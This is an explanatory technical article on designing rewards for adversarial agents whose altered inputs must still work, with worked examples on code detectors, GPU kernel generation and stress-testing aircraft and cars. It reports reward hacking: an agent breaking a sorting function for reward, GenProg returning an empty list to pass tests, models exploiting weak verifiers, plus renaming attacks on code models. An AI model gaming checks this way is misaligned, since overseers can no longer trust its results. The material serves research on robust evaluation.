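# Reward design for adversarial agents whose modified inputs must still work

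## What does it mean for an adversarial agent to keep its input working?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output. The familiar cases are images, where small changes to many pixels can alter a classifier's answer while a person still sees the same picture. Programs, texts and data records are harder to alter without breaking them, because they consist of discrete parts such as commands, words and column entries. Changing a single part can stop a program from running or turn a sentence into nonsense.

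An adversarial agent is a learning system that searches for changes to an input and earns a reward when the changed input makes a target system err. The result counts only if the changed input has functional validity, meaning that it still does what the original did or still obeys the rules of its domain. For example, a detector that misjudges a program only after the changes have broken it may have no weakness that matters, since nobody would run the program. This requirement is hard to build into the reward, which software has to compute thousands of times without a person checking each result.

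### How the agent learns

These agents usually learn by reinforcement learning. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this as learning to maximise a numerical reward through repeated trial and error. The agent starts in a state, which is the situation as the agent can observe it. It then takes an action, which changes the state, and receives a reward.

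A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. The rule may involve chance, so that in a given state the agent renames a variable seven times in ten and reorders two lines otherwise. An episode is one attempt, from the original input to the final changed version, and the rewards of an episode add up to its return. Many systems count later rewards for less. In the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the return is then

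G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy, written J, is the return it yields on average, and training adjusts the policy so that J rises. Nothing outside the reward enters this process. If two changed inputs earn the same reward, training reinforces the steps that led to both, even if one input works and the other does not.

### A sorting function under test

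Suppose a tester has a defect-detection model, which takes in source code and reports whether it contains a bug. The tester wants to know whether harmless rewriting can change the report, and trains an agent to do the rewriting. The starting point is a correct function that sorts a list of whole numbers:

```
def arrange(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(n):
        for j in range(n - 1 - i):
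            if items[j] > items[j + 1]:
                items[j], items[j + 1] = items[j + 1], items[j]
    return items
```

The function sorts a list by repeatedly going through it and swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, so each pass moves the largest remaining number to its place at the end. The detector reports no defect in the function. The state is the current text of the function, an action is one edit, and an episode ends after ten edits or as soon as the report changes. The reward is 1 if the report changes and 0 otherwise.

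In one episode, the agent renames `items` to `values` throughout and rewrites the comparison as `values[j + 1] < values[j]`. For whole numbers, the new comparison is equivalent to the old one, so the function still sorts every list. If the detector now reports a defect, it is wrong, and the tester has found an error in the detector.

In another episode the agent changes `n - 1 - i` to `n - 2 - i`, so the inner loop stops one place early and never touches the last number in the list. Given 3, 1, 2, the function returns 1, 3, 2. The detector again reports a defect, this time correctly. The episode still earns 1 because the reward compares the new report with the original function's label, which stopped being true when the edit broke the sort.

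The valid rewrite follows a published case. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) tested code2vec, a model that predicts a suitable name for a piece of code. The model labelled a sorting function "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes` made it predict "contains" with 99.97%, and declaring an unused variable made it predict "escape" with 100%. The function sorted as before in both cases. Yefet and colleagues found these edits by following the model's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in its input, rather than by training an agent on rewards. Like an adversarial agent, though, they had to produce a program that behaves like the original and receives a wrong label.

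Rewriting code without changing its behaviour can still mislead detectors, though some are affected more than others. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested lost accuracy on such rewrites, while one, UniXCoder, lost only 0.1% on average. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) found a substantial gap between benchmark scores and robustness to rewriting in models that look for pieces of code doing the same job. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that rewrites of the sort ordinary developers make can mislead even AI agents that analyse vulnerabilities over many steps.

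### Objects and features

A model works on numbers derived from a program, called its features, rather than on the program itself. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) base their account of validity on this difference in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space, and write φ(z) = x for the mapping that turns an object z into its features x.

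A crude detector might receive only four counts: loops, function calls, comparisons and swaps. The original sorting function and the valid rewrite both have the counts (2, 3, 1, 1). So does the broken one, because changing a 1 to a 2 in the loop bound affects none of the counts. Nobody could tell from these features alone which of the three functions sort. A change to the features may also correspond to no working function. For example, suppose an analysis of the detector shows that changing the counts to (0, 0, 1, 1) would change its report. A function with no loops and no calls can make only one comparison and one swap, so no function with those counts sorts lists of every length.

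This hardly matters for images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately and nearly any small change to the numbers gives another picture. In software, as Pierazzi and colleagues point out, φ typically has no inverse and no gradient to follow. An edit can also change features the attacker didn't target. For example, adding a call to a library function means adding its arguments and perhaps an import line, and each of these may shift other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes "side-effect features" and write the result as x + δ + η, where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. In general nobody can compute η in advance, and it may raise or lower the model's score.

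One can prove that if no permitted change to an object's features fools the model, then no permitted change to the object itself will. The converse also requires that, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows a valid edit that produces exactly that change. Software rarely meets this condition, so an attack demonstrated only on feature lists may not be possible with any working program. An agent that edits the object itself doesn't have to translate feature changes into edits, but it does have to search through edits and observe their effects.

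### Four constraints on a valid change

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that such a search must satisfy, and recommend that anyone designing an attack state all four. Earlier work had occasionally mentioned these constraints but had not treated them as a set.

The available transformations are the edits the attacker can make automatically. Edits to an image must keep pixel values between 0 and 255. For the sorting function, the tester might permit renaming and reordering but not deleting.

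Preserved semantics requires the changed object to still do what the original did. This requirement is closest to functional validity. The tester of the sorting function would check it by running the function.

Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. It is hard to check automatically, so the checks are typically manual, and researchers have often relied on user studies with domain experts.

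A change is robust to preprocessing if it survives routine cleaning that doesn't use machine learning, such as filtering noise from audio or removing unused code from programs. A tool that strips unused declarations, for example, would remove the unused variable that made code2vec predict "escape". *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* criticises hand-made rewrites in general for a similar reason, since they often leave patterns that a defender can recognise and remove.

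Together the constraints turn the attack into an optimisation problem. Let T be a sequence of edits and T(z) the object after them. Let f be the highest score that the model gives to any other label, minus its score for the label the attacker wants, so that f is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The attacker looks for the available T that makes f(φ(T(z))) as small as possible, subject to three conditions:

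- z and T(z) agree on every test in a chosen suite Υ;
- T(z) passes every plausibility test in a set Π;
- A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A in a set Λ.

The reward of 1 for a changed report covers only the part about f. It omits everything below the colon, so the broken sorting function could earn the full reward.

### Why the definition relies on tests

The first condition requires agreement only on a chosen suite of tests, not on all inputs. Pierazzi and colleagues define two objects as semantically equivalent "with respect to" the suite, so the same pair may be equivalent under one suite and different under another.

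They settle for this because program equivalence is undecidable, which means no procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. To see why using the sorting function, suppose such a procedure existed. Take any program P and any input to it, and write a new function that first runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then sorts its list exactly as `arrange` does. If P eventually stops, the new function behaves like `arrange` on every list. If P runs forever, the new function never returns anything. Checking whether the two functions are equivalent would therefore determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the equivalence procedure cannot exist.

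The proof rules out a method that works for every pair, but many particular pairs are easy to settle. For example, consistently renaming a local variable inside `arrange` provably leaves the behaviour unchanged. No automatic checker (a procedure that decides whether a changed input is valid) can always give an answer and never be wrong about arbitrary programs. Some checkers err by rejecting working programs, while test suites mostly err by accepting broken ones.

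How easily this happens depends on the tests. The broken function from the second episode sorts everything except the last number, so it passes on any list that already ends with its largest element. A tester who tries 2, 1, 3 and 5, 4, 9 and 1, 2, 3 sees three correct results. Adding 3, 1, 2 exposes the fault at once. (How to choose the inputs, and when to run them, is a subject of its own.)

A test suite also reflects a decision about which behaviour matters. `arrange` rearranges the list it receives. A rewrite that left this list unchanged and returned a sorted copy would always return the same value as the original but would break any program that relied on the list itself having changed. Whether such a rewrite is valid depends on what the tester compares. Pierazzi and colleagues allow tests to compare internal behaviour, such as the sequence of instructions a program executes, as well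 as output.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The idea has changed little as coding agents have grown stronger. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, describes it as obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task.

Skalse and colleagues made the notion formal. They compare a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the designer can measure. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order. Suppose one policy in the sorting example makes only harmless rewrites and changes the detector's report in 30 episodes out of 100. Another always shortens the loop, which breaks the function, and changes the report in 90. The proxy gives 1 for each changed report, so the policies average 0.3 and 0.9 per episode.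 The true reward also requires that the function still sorts, so they average 0.3 and 0. The pair is therefore hackable, and training on the proxy favours the policy that breaks the function.

Skalse and colleagues prove that across all policies, including those that act partly at random, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one is constant. A pair counts as hackable if a harmful swap of policies exists, even if training would never find it. For any finite set of policies, non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist.

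*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving for a driving agent. This definition suits cases where a sensible base policy exists. If the tester's agent starts with random edits that never produce a valid success, its true reward is already zero, so learning to break every function does not lower it and would not count as hacking. Most testers would still call that hacking, and the broader definition includes it.

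### Three ways to fail

An agent in the tester's position can go wrong in three ways, and they call for different responses.

The simplest case is a broken input. The function no longer sorts, and an adequate test would show it. The reward in the running example does not check whether the function still sorts, so the flaw is in the reward.

An input can also work but be implausible. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, distinguish what a program does when it runs from what its names and layout convey to a developer. In one of their examples, an earlier attack had renamed a variable from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. The program ran as before, but the name would look odd to a reviewer. On a scale from 1 (very unnatural) to 5, developers in their study rated the earlier attack's output 2.18 on average and the output of a method that picks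 fitting names 3.95.

Later work casts doubt on the second figure. In *Evaluate-and-Purify*, Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4 score a large set of examples produced by the same method. The average was 1.94 out of 5, and they concluded that over 80% of the examples from leading attacks of this type were detectable. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4 saw the original next to the altered version, which makes an odd name easier to spot, and was specifically told to assess whether each name suited its role. Still, a gap of two points on a five-point scale suggests that a verdict on plausibility depends a good deal on the judge, unlike a check of whether a function correctly sorts 3, 1, 2.

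The remaining failure occurs when the checker passes a broken input. The classic case also involves sorting, though the system had no adversarial aim and used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program to GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving patches. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order.

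*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately creates the same situation, again without an adversarial aim, by training a language model on a small puzzle. The correct answer is a string of twelve digits, each 1 or 2, and the checker inspects only the last two. It never rejects a correct answer, but a random string passes one time in four and is entirely correct only one time in 4,096. Every string that passes gets the same reward, whether or not the other ten digits are correct. A penalty subtracted from the reward whenever the checker finds a violation would not affect these strings, however large it was, because the checker finds no violation in them.

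## How can a reward include the requirement that the input still works?

The tester's reward is 1 for a changed report, whether or not the function still sorts. To account for functional validity, the tester has to use the checker's result in training. The reward can include a penalty for violations or be zero for invalid inputs. Alternatively, the tester can set a separate limit on how often violations occur, or restrict the agent to changes that look safe.

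In the formulas below, S is 1 if the detector's report changes and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 if the checker finds a violation and 0 otherwise.

### Penalties and gates

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount, λ, whenever the checker finds a violation:

R = S − λV

A gate gives no reward at all unless the checker passes the input:

R = S(1 − V)

With λ set to 0.5, an episode earns the following:

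| Outcome | Penalty of 0.5 | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Function sorts, report changes | 1 | 1 |
| Function sorts, report stays the same | 0 | 0 |
| Function broken, report changes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Function broken, report stays the same | −0.5 | 0 |

The gate gives the same reward to an edit that breaks the function as to one that keeps it working but doesn't change the report, so the agent cannot tell from the reward which of the two it made. With the penalty, the two get different rewards, but a broken function that changes the report also gets a higher reward than a working one that doesn't.

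Recall the policy that made only harmless rewrites and averaged 0.3 per episode, and the one that always broke the function and averaged 0.9. If the checker catches every break, the gate cuts the 0.9 to 0. A penalty of 0.5 cuts it only to 0.4, so breaking the function still pays better, while a penalty of 1 cuts it to −0.1. (How to choose the amount is a question of its own.)

Both forms need only a yes or no about the finished function, so the checker can run once per episode. Under a gate, a wrong "no" takes away the whole reward for a working function that fooled the detector, instead of only λ. A wrong "yes" gives a broken function the full reward under either form. If the tests caught only half of the shortened loops, regardless of the detector's output, the policy that breaks the function would average 0.45 under the gate and again score higher than the honest one.

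Some systems also end the episode when a violation occurs. *MIST-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write software tests, applies a large penalty and ends the episode as soon as a test fails to compile or run. This ties the penalty to the step that caused it, but requires a check after every step.

### A limit on violations

A constraint states the limit separately from the reward. Let J be the average return of the policy, as before, J_V its average number of violations per episode, and b the highest average the tester will accept. The task is then to

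maximise J subject to J_V ≤ b.

A common way to train for this is to turn the limit back into a penalty, but one whose weight changes during training. The agent maximises

J − λ(J_V − b)

and after each round of training the weight, called the multiplier, moves to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_V − b))

where η is a small step size. Suppose the tester accepts broken functions in 5% of episodes and the current policy breaks 60%. With η at 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.055. It keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit, and falls again, though never below zero, once the policy is under it. It doesn't always settle smoothly.

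In any one round, a broken function lowers the agent's reward by λ, just as a fixed penalty would. The tester, however, chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of a penalty for each one, which is easier when nobody knows how much a changed report is worth. The checker therefore has to measure the rate correctly. If it misses half of all breaks, a policy measured at the 5% limit actually breaks 10% of its functions.

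The limit also applies to the policy as a whole, not to any single input, so even with a perfect checker, one function in twenty may be broken. The tester must remove those functions before counting the detector's errors.

### Allowing only safe actions

Action restriction, also called masking, applies the check before the edit instead of after it. A policy usually gives every possible action a ‌score z and converts the scores into probabilities. With ν(s, a) equal to 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is not, the restricted policy is

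π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) exp(z_a) / Σ_j ν(s, j) exp(z_j)

In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) give an example with four actions that have equal scores, so each starts with a probability of 0.25. Ruling one out raises the others to 0.33, and training then doesn't change the excluded action's score. They prove that the resulting update is still correct for the restricted policy.

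The tester might always allow the agent to rename a variable, but allow it to delete one only where nothing uses it. The tester therefore needs a way to judge every candidate edit in every state before running the result. If these judgements are right, the agent never makes an invalid attempt, so it gets no signal from one. But if the tester mistakenly allows an edit that breaks the function, the broken function earns the full reward because nothing checks it afterwards.

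When the rules for valid actions are known exactly, restricting the agent to those actions can work far better than penalizing invalid ones. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game where an agent with no adversarial aim directs workers to gather resources. Most orders are invalid because they address an empty square or a unit the agent doesn't control. About 2 of the 16 squares on the smallest map hold a unit that can take orders, and about 2 of 576 on the largest. With masking, which blocks invalid orders, the agent scored 40 points on every map. With penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order, it never averaged more than 1 point on any map of 10 by 10 squares or larger.

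Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so training that makes an action less likely where it is invalid also makes it less likely in states the agent hasn't reached yet. In their example, an agent walking down a corridor learns not to use "descend" and has almost stopped trying it by the time it reaches the staircase. They prove that under certain conditions the probability of the action falls exponentially before its first valid use. By the same mechanism, a penalty for deleting variables that the function needs could also teach the tester's agent not to delete unused ones.

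A drawback of masking is that the agent doesn't learn what makes an action valid. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score fell from 40 to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the largest. Zabounidis and colleagues reduced this dependence on the mask by also training the network to predict which actions are valid. Their agent scored 43.2 with its own predictions and 43.9 with the true mask.

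### The reward for GPT-5's kernels

The best-documented gates come from work on agents that write GPU kernels, the small, speed-critical programs that run on graphics processors. These agents aren't adversarial, but their task has the same structure. The agent replaces a reference program with a new one, and a faster program counts only if its outputs stay the same.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe such a reward in full. A kernel that fails to compile or gives a wrong output earns 0. A correct kernel earns

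R = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + speedup − 1.8))

The speedup is the running time of a version produced by TorchInductor, a standard compiler, divided by the running time of the new kernel. A speedup of 2 means that the kernel takes half as long. The 1 is a bonus for correctness, and the logistic function squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1. For a speedup of 1, the exponent is −(1 + 1 − 1.8) = −0.2, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.819), or about 0.55. Other values follow in the same way:

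| Kernel | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile, or gives a wrong output | 0 |
| Correct, speedup close to 0 | 0.31 |
| Correct, speedup 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Correct, speedup 1 | 0.55 |
| Correct, speedup 2 | 0.77 |
| Correct, speedup 4 | 0.96 |

A correct kernel earns about 0.31 even if it is hundreds of times slower than the compiler's version. Replacing a wrong kernel with a correct one, even one this slow, therefore adds more reward than doubling the speed of a kernel that already matches the compiler's version in speed, which adds 0.22.

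The shift of 1.8 controls this balance. With a shift of 0, the slowest correct kernel would earn 0.73 and one with a speedup of 2 would earn 0.95, leaving little reason to work on speed. With a shift of 4, the same kernels would earn 0.05 and 0.27, so correctness alone would earn almost nothing.

The grader compiles the kernel, runs it and the reference on a set of test inputs, and checks that every output matches within 0.001. It measures speed, over 100 timed runs, only if all the outputs match. Additional checks give 0 to programs that avoid the task, for example by never running the new kernel.

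After training, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved correctly on the first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The average speedup rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so a typical correct kernel was still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of shift. They also point out that the average now included harder problems that the trained model had solved, where large speedups are less common. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, but the pattern is what we would expect from the table.

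Other kernel rewards have a similar gate but rank the correct kernels differently. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct kernel 0.3 plus its speedup, with no upper limit, and gives any other kernel 0. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) penalizes an incorrect kernel with −1, however fast it is, and gives a correct one 1, 2 or 3 depending on which of two baselines it beats by more than 5%.

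Dai and colleagues also trained a version whose reward was the raw speedup for correct kernels and the same −1 for incorrect ones. It passed the correctness check on 96.8% of problems, compared with 98.8% for the other version, but beat the compiler on only 60.4%, compared with 96.8%. They argue that raw speedup favours easy problems and occasional extreme measurements. Both versions received the same penalty for incorrect kernels, which may explain why their correctness rates were close.

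### Adaptive stress testing

Some kinds of validity are a matter of degree, unlike the correctness of a kernel. In adaptive stress testing, an agent looks for disturbances that make a simulated vehicle or aircraft fail. The agent might control the wind, sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, while the system under test reacts as it normally would. The changed input is the sequence of disturbances, which is valid to the extent that it is plausible.

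Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The failure they looked for was a near mid-air collision, which Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The reward has three parts:

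- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the episode ends in a failure;
- −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the episode was from a failure;
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s.

The distance term guides the agent toward failures before it has found any. An episode in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart earns more than one in which they pass 2,000 feet apart, even though both end safely. Lee and colleagues report that a suitable distance measure can greatly speed up the search.

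The likelihood term penalizes unlikely disturbances, because the logarithm of a probability becomes more negative as the probability gets smaller. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum over an episode measures how likely the whole sequence of disturbances was.

Suppose a collision earns a bonus of 100 and each episode has three disturbances, with simple probabilities standing in for the densities a real simulator would supply. The agent might cause a collision with three strong gusts, each with a probability of 0.1. The logarithms add up to −6.9, so the episode earns 93.1. Or it might cause one with two ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, followed by a violent last-second turn by the other pilot that has a probability of one in a million. The logarithms then add up to −15.2, and the episode earns 84.8. The gusts are 4,000 times as likely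 and earn more, so training steers the agent toward them. If the aircraft instead pass 600 feet apart after three ordinary disturbances, the episode earns −602.1, far less than even the improbable collision.

The reward can penalize implausible disturbances instead of forbidding them. Lee and colleagues point out that in many settings the agent can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid the crash. It is therefore more useful to look for the most likely failures. A ban would need a cut-off, and would treat a disturbance just inside it like an everyday one and a disturbance just outside it as impossible. Rare things do happen to aircraft, and an engineer may want to know about a rare failure if there is no likelier one. Finding the most likely failure also puts an upper limit on how likely any other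 failure can be, as Koren and colleagues note. The penalty still rules out any disturbance with zero probability under the model, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

The checker here is a probability model, so the results depend on its accuracy. If the model underestimates how often pilots react late, the agent will favour other failures and rank late reactions too low. The bonus for a failure must also be large enough compared with the distance penalty. If there were no bonus and the penalty for a miss were only 5, three ordinary disturbances and a miss would total −7.1 and score higher than the collision caused by the last-second turn. The method is still in use, for example on ships and other maritime systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

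*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) rewards valid crashes and penalises invalid ones. Its agent drives a car on a simulated two-lane highway and tries to make a self-driving car crash into it. A crash is valid only if the agent left a safe distance when it cut in or braked, and didn't drive into the other car from behind. The agent earns 30 points for a valid crash. For an invalid one, it loses a fifth of a point for each metre by which the gap fell short of the safe distance. For example, if the agent cuts in at 20 metres per second ahead of a car doing 25, the safe distance is 32.5 metres. If it leaves only 10 metres, it is 22.5 metres short and loses 4.5 points. The agent also earns a little at each step for getting closer than the safe distance, which guides it towards a crash.

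With the same testing budget, this agent found more valid crashes than an earlier one that earned a reward for every crash. A simpler search through fixed sequences of actions, which couldn't react to the other car, also found more than the earlier agent. The same rules defined the reward and the final count, so the result shows that the agent learned to satisfy those rules, but not whether a human driver would find the crashes realistic.

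### When every attempt earns zero

If a policy never produces a valid success, a gate gives every episode a reward of 0, so the policy has no reward signal to learn from. The distance term and a graded penalty don't have this weakness.

This follows directly from how the agent learns. In the basic policy-gradient method, training changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed. If every return is 0, so is every change. Many systems that train language models compare a group of attempts at the same task instead. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets out, attempt i with reward R_i gets the weight

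A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If all rewards in the group are equal, the weight is 0 divided by 0, and standard implementations set it to 0. The model therefore learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

An adversarial agent can easily end up in this position, because a gate requires it to keep the function working and fool the detector in the same episode. Suppose each of ten random edits has an 80% chance of leaving the sorting function intact, and the function works at the end only if all ten do. It then survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one in twenty of the surviving functions changes the report, an episode succeeds with a probability p of about 0.0054. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the chance of seeing no success in K independent attempts as (1 − p)^K.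 With 16 attempts per group, about 92% of groups would contain no success and so provide no signal.

A fixed penalty doesn't solve the problem. If every attempt breaks the function and leaves the report unchanged, each earns −λ, so the rewards are again all equal. If some of the broken functions change the report, the agent gets a signal for changing the report but none for keeping the function working.

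*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied the problem with a non-adversarial puzzle. A small language model had to find a route through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and earned a reward only for a fully correct route. It never found one by itself, and four training methods, including some designed for rare rewards, left its success rate at zero. One reason is that two of the methods judge an intermediate step by whether attempts continuing from it succeed, and none did. On a smaller network, where the model started with about 20% success, all four methods worked.

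Mixing in easier puzzles with five branches of five nodes worked, without any change to the training method. The choice of easier puzzles mattered because with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then stop. With branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly, which didn't help on the large network either.

The same problem occurs in kernel training, which is closer to the tester's setting. Under Baronio and colleagues' gate, many kernels earned 0 even though they were nearly correct, often one small fix away from compiling. A model with 7 billion parameters failed to learn the task, so they used a stronger one with 32 billion. Tehrani and colleagues chose GPT-5 because rewards for smaller models quickly stopped rising. *MusaCoder* (2026) reports accuracy close to zero on several basic types of operation in early tests, and adds training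 examples for them so that invalid kernels don't dominate the later reinforcement learning. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, likewise train a small model on working kernels before they introduce any reward.

Partial credit is the obvious alternative, but it can weaken the requirement that the gate was meant to enforce. When Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding kernels for compiling or running, the model produced kernels that compiled but weren't correct. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) uses a penalty that shrinks as a kernel passes more tests. A kernel that doesn't compile gets −3, and one that compiles but fails some tests gets −2 times the fraction it fails. A correct kernel gets the base-2 logarithm of its speedup over the original program, limited to between −0.5 and 4,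 minus a small amount for unsteady running times.

An agent can follow this reward step by step towards a working kernel. But a kernel that fails one test in five loses 0.4, while a correct kernel that runs at half the original speed gets −0.5 or less, so the broken kernel ranks higher on these terms. The full reward adds a learned score for the structure of the code, which may reverse the order in particular cases but is not guaranteed to.

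Baronio and colleagues gave a broken kernel partial credit when a later revision worked. Their model revises each kernel over several turns, and each turn earns its own score plus a discounted share of the scores that follow, with a discount factor of 0.4. A wrong kernel scores 0 itself. If the next revision is correct and matches the baseline's speed, it scores 1.3, and the wrong kernel before it receives 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. The reward rose steadily during this training, whereas it had levelled off in training on single attempts. With 16 tries of eight revisions each, both models solved 82% of the test problems, but the model trained on revisions reached an average speedup of 1.10, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on single attempts.

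## How large must a penalty be, and when is no penalty enough?

A penalty stops the agent from breaking the sorting function only if it exceeds the extra reward the agent gets from breaking the function instead of making valid edits. Suppose the reward for a changed report is now 10 instead of 1. Valid edits still change the report 30% of the time, for an average reward of 3 per episode, while breaking edits change it 90% of the time, for an average of 9. If the checker catches every break, a penalty p reduces the 9 to 9 − p, which is less than 3 once p exceeds 6.

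Raising the penalty further doesn't change which policy is best. An agent that makes only valid edits never incurs it, so its average reward is 3 whether the penalty is 7 or 7,000.

### Safe value functions

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a large class of problems. It considers a system, such as a robot, that must never enter certain failure states, and subtracts a penalty from the return if the system enters one. There is a finite threshold p* such that, for every penalty above it, every policy that maximizes the return avoids failure wherever that is possible. These policies also earn as much as any policy that avoids failure can. The value function gives the highest return obtainable from each state, and the paper calls it safe when its optimal policies have both properties.

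The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within a fixed time. The sorting task fits these assumptions fairly well if the checker is perfect, because an edit always produces the same text and an episode lasts at most ten edits.

The last assumption concerns states that have not failed yet but from which failure is certain. Suppose the function has three faults, each needing its own edit, and the agent has two edits left. The checker hasn't run yet, but the finished function will be broken whatever the agent does. Massiani and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure. Forbidding only the failure states is not enough, because the agent may reach a state from which it can no longer avoid them.

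The penalty keeps the agent inside the kernel by making every state outside it unattractive. Let T be the longest possible time until failure outside the kernel, and R the highest reward available per step there. The return from such a state is then at most

R(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) − γᵀp

A policy that stays inside the kernel never pays the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on p. As p grows, the bound above falls without limit, so once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying.

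Because of the factor γᵀ, a late penalty has to be much larger than an early one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot drives along a shelf. It loses reward while on the shelf, unless it reaches the far end, and gains reward while it falls off the edge. The penalty comes only when it hits the ground. With the settings from the authors' plots, their formula gives a threshold of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that if one failure leads to another, it is better to penalize the first.

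The threshold also depends on how much reward the agent can earn on paths that end in failure. In another example, a satellite has to reach a certain orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earned a reward only for settling in the orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When it instead earned 1 for every step spent near the right height, at whatever speed, it could collect rewards before failing, and the penalty had to be 111. The tester's agent resembles the second case, because broken functions change the report more often than working ones do.

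### Why large penalties are harder to use in practice

The theorem describes the best possible policy, but training has to find that policy by trial and error. At first, the tester's agent makes edits that rarely change the report and often break the function. If the penalty is large, nearly everything it tries loses reward. Leaving the function alone earns 0, so the agent may learn to do that before it finds a valid rewrite that changes the report.

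In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration or numerical problems, and suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough. They also leave open whether their theorem holds for neural networks, in which changing the value of one state changes the values of others. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used penalties of 1 and 1,000 as baselines for its own method. For a simulated quadrotor, it started both baselines from a policy already trained to fly without a penalty, so that poor initial exploration wouldn't spoil the comparison.

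Many training methods also reward the agent for varying its actions, which changes the theorem. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty is then exact, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. In the sorting example, suppose the agent chooses between one valid and one breaking edit. With a perfect checker, the optimal policy under such a method breaks the function with probability

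1 / (1 + e^((p − 6)/α))

where α, called the temperature, sets how strongly training rewards variety. With α at 1, a penalty of 10 leaves a probability of 1.8%. With α at 5, the same penalty leaves 31%. A larger penalty brings the probability as close to zero as the tester likes, but never to zero. The paper proves that above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is nevertheless safe, so the tester could train with variety and then always use the most likely edit.

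Smooth penalties, which grow gradually from zero, have a similar weakness. A designer may prefer them because gradual changes are easier to optimise. Let x be the share of episodes in which the agent breaks the function, and suppose the tester subtracts (c/2)x². Each extra break gains 6 on average, so the agent's best share is x = 6/c. Reducing that share to 5% requires c = 120, and reducing it to 1% requires c = 600. A few breaks always increase the agent's total reward, because the penalty is almost flat for very small x.

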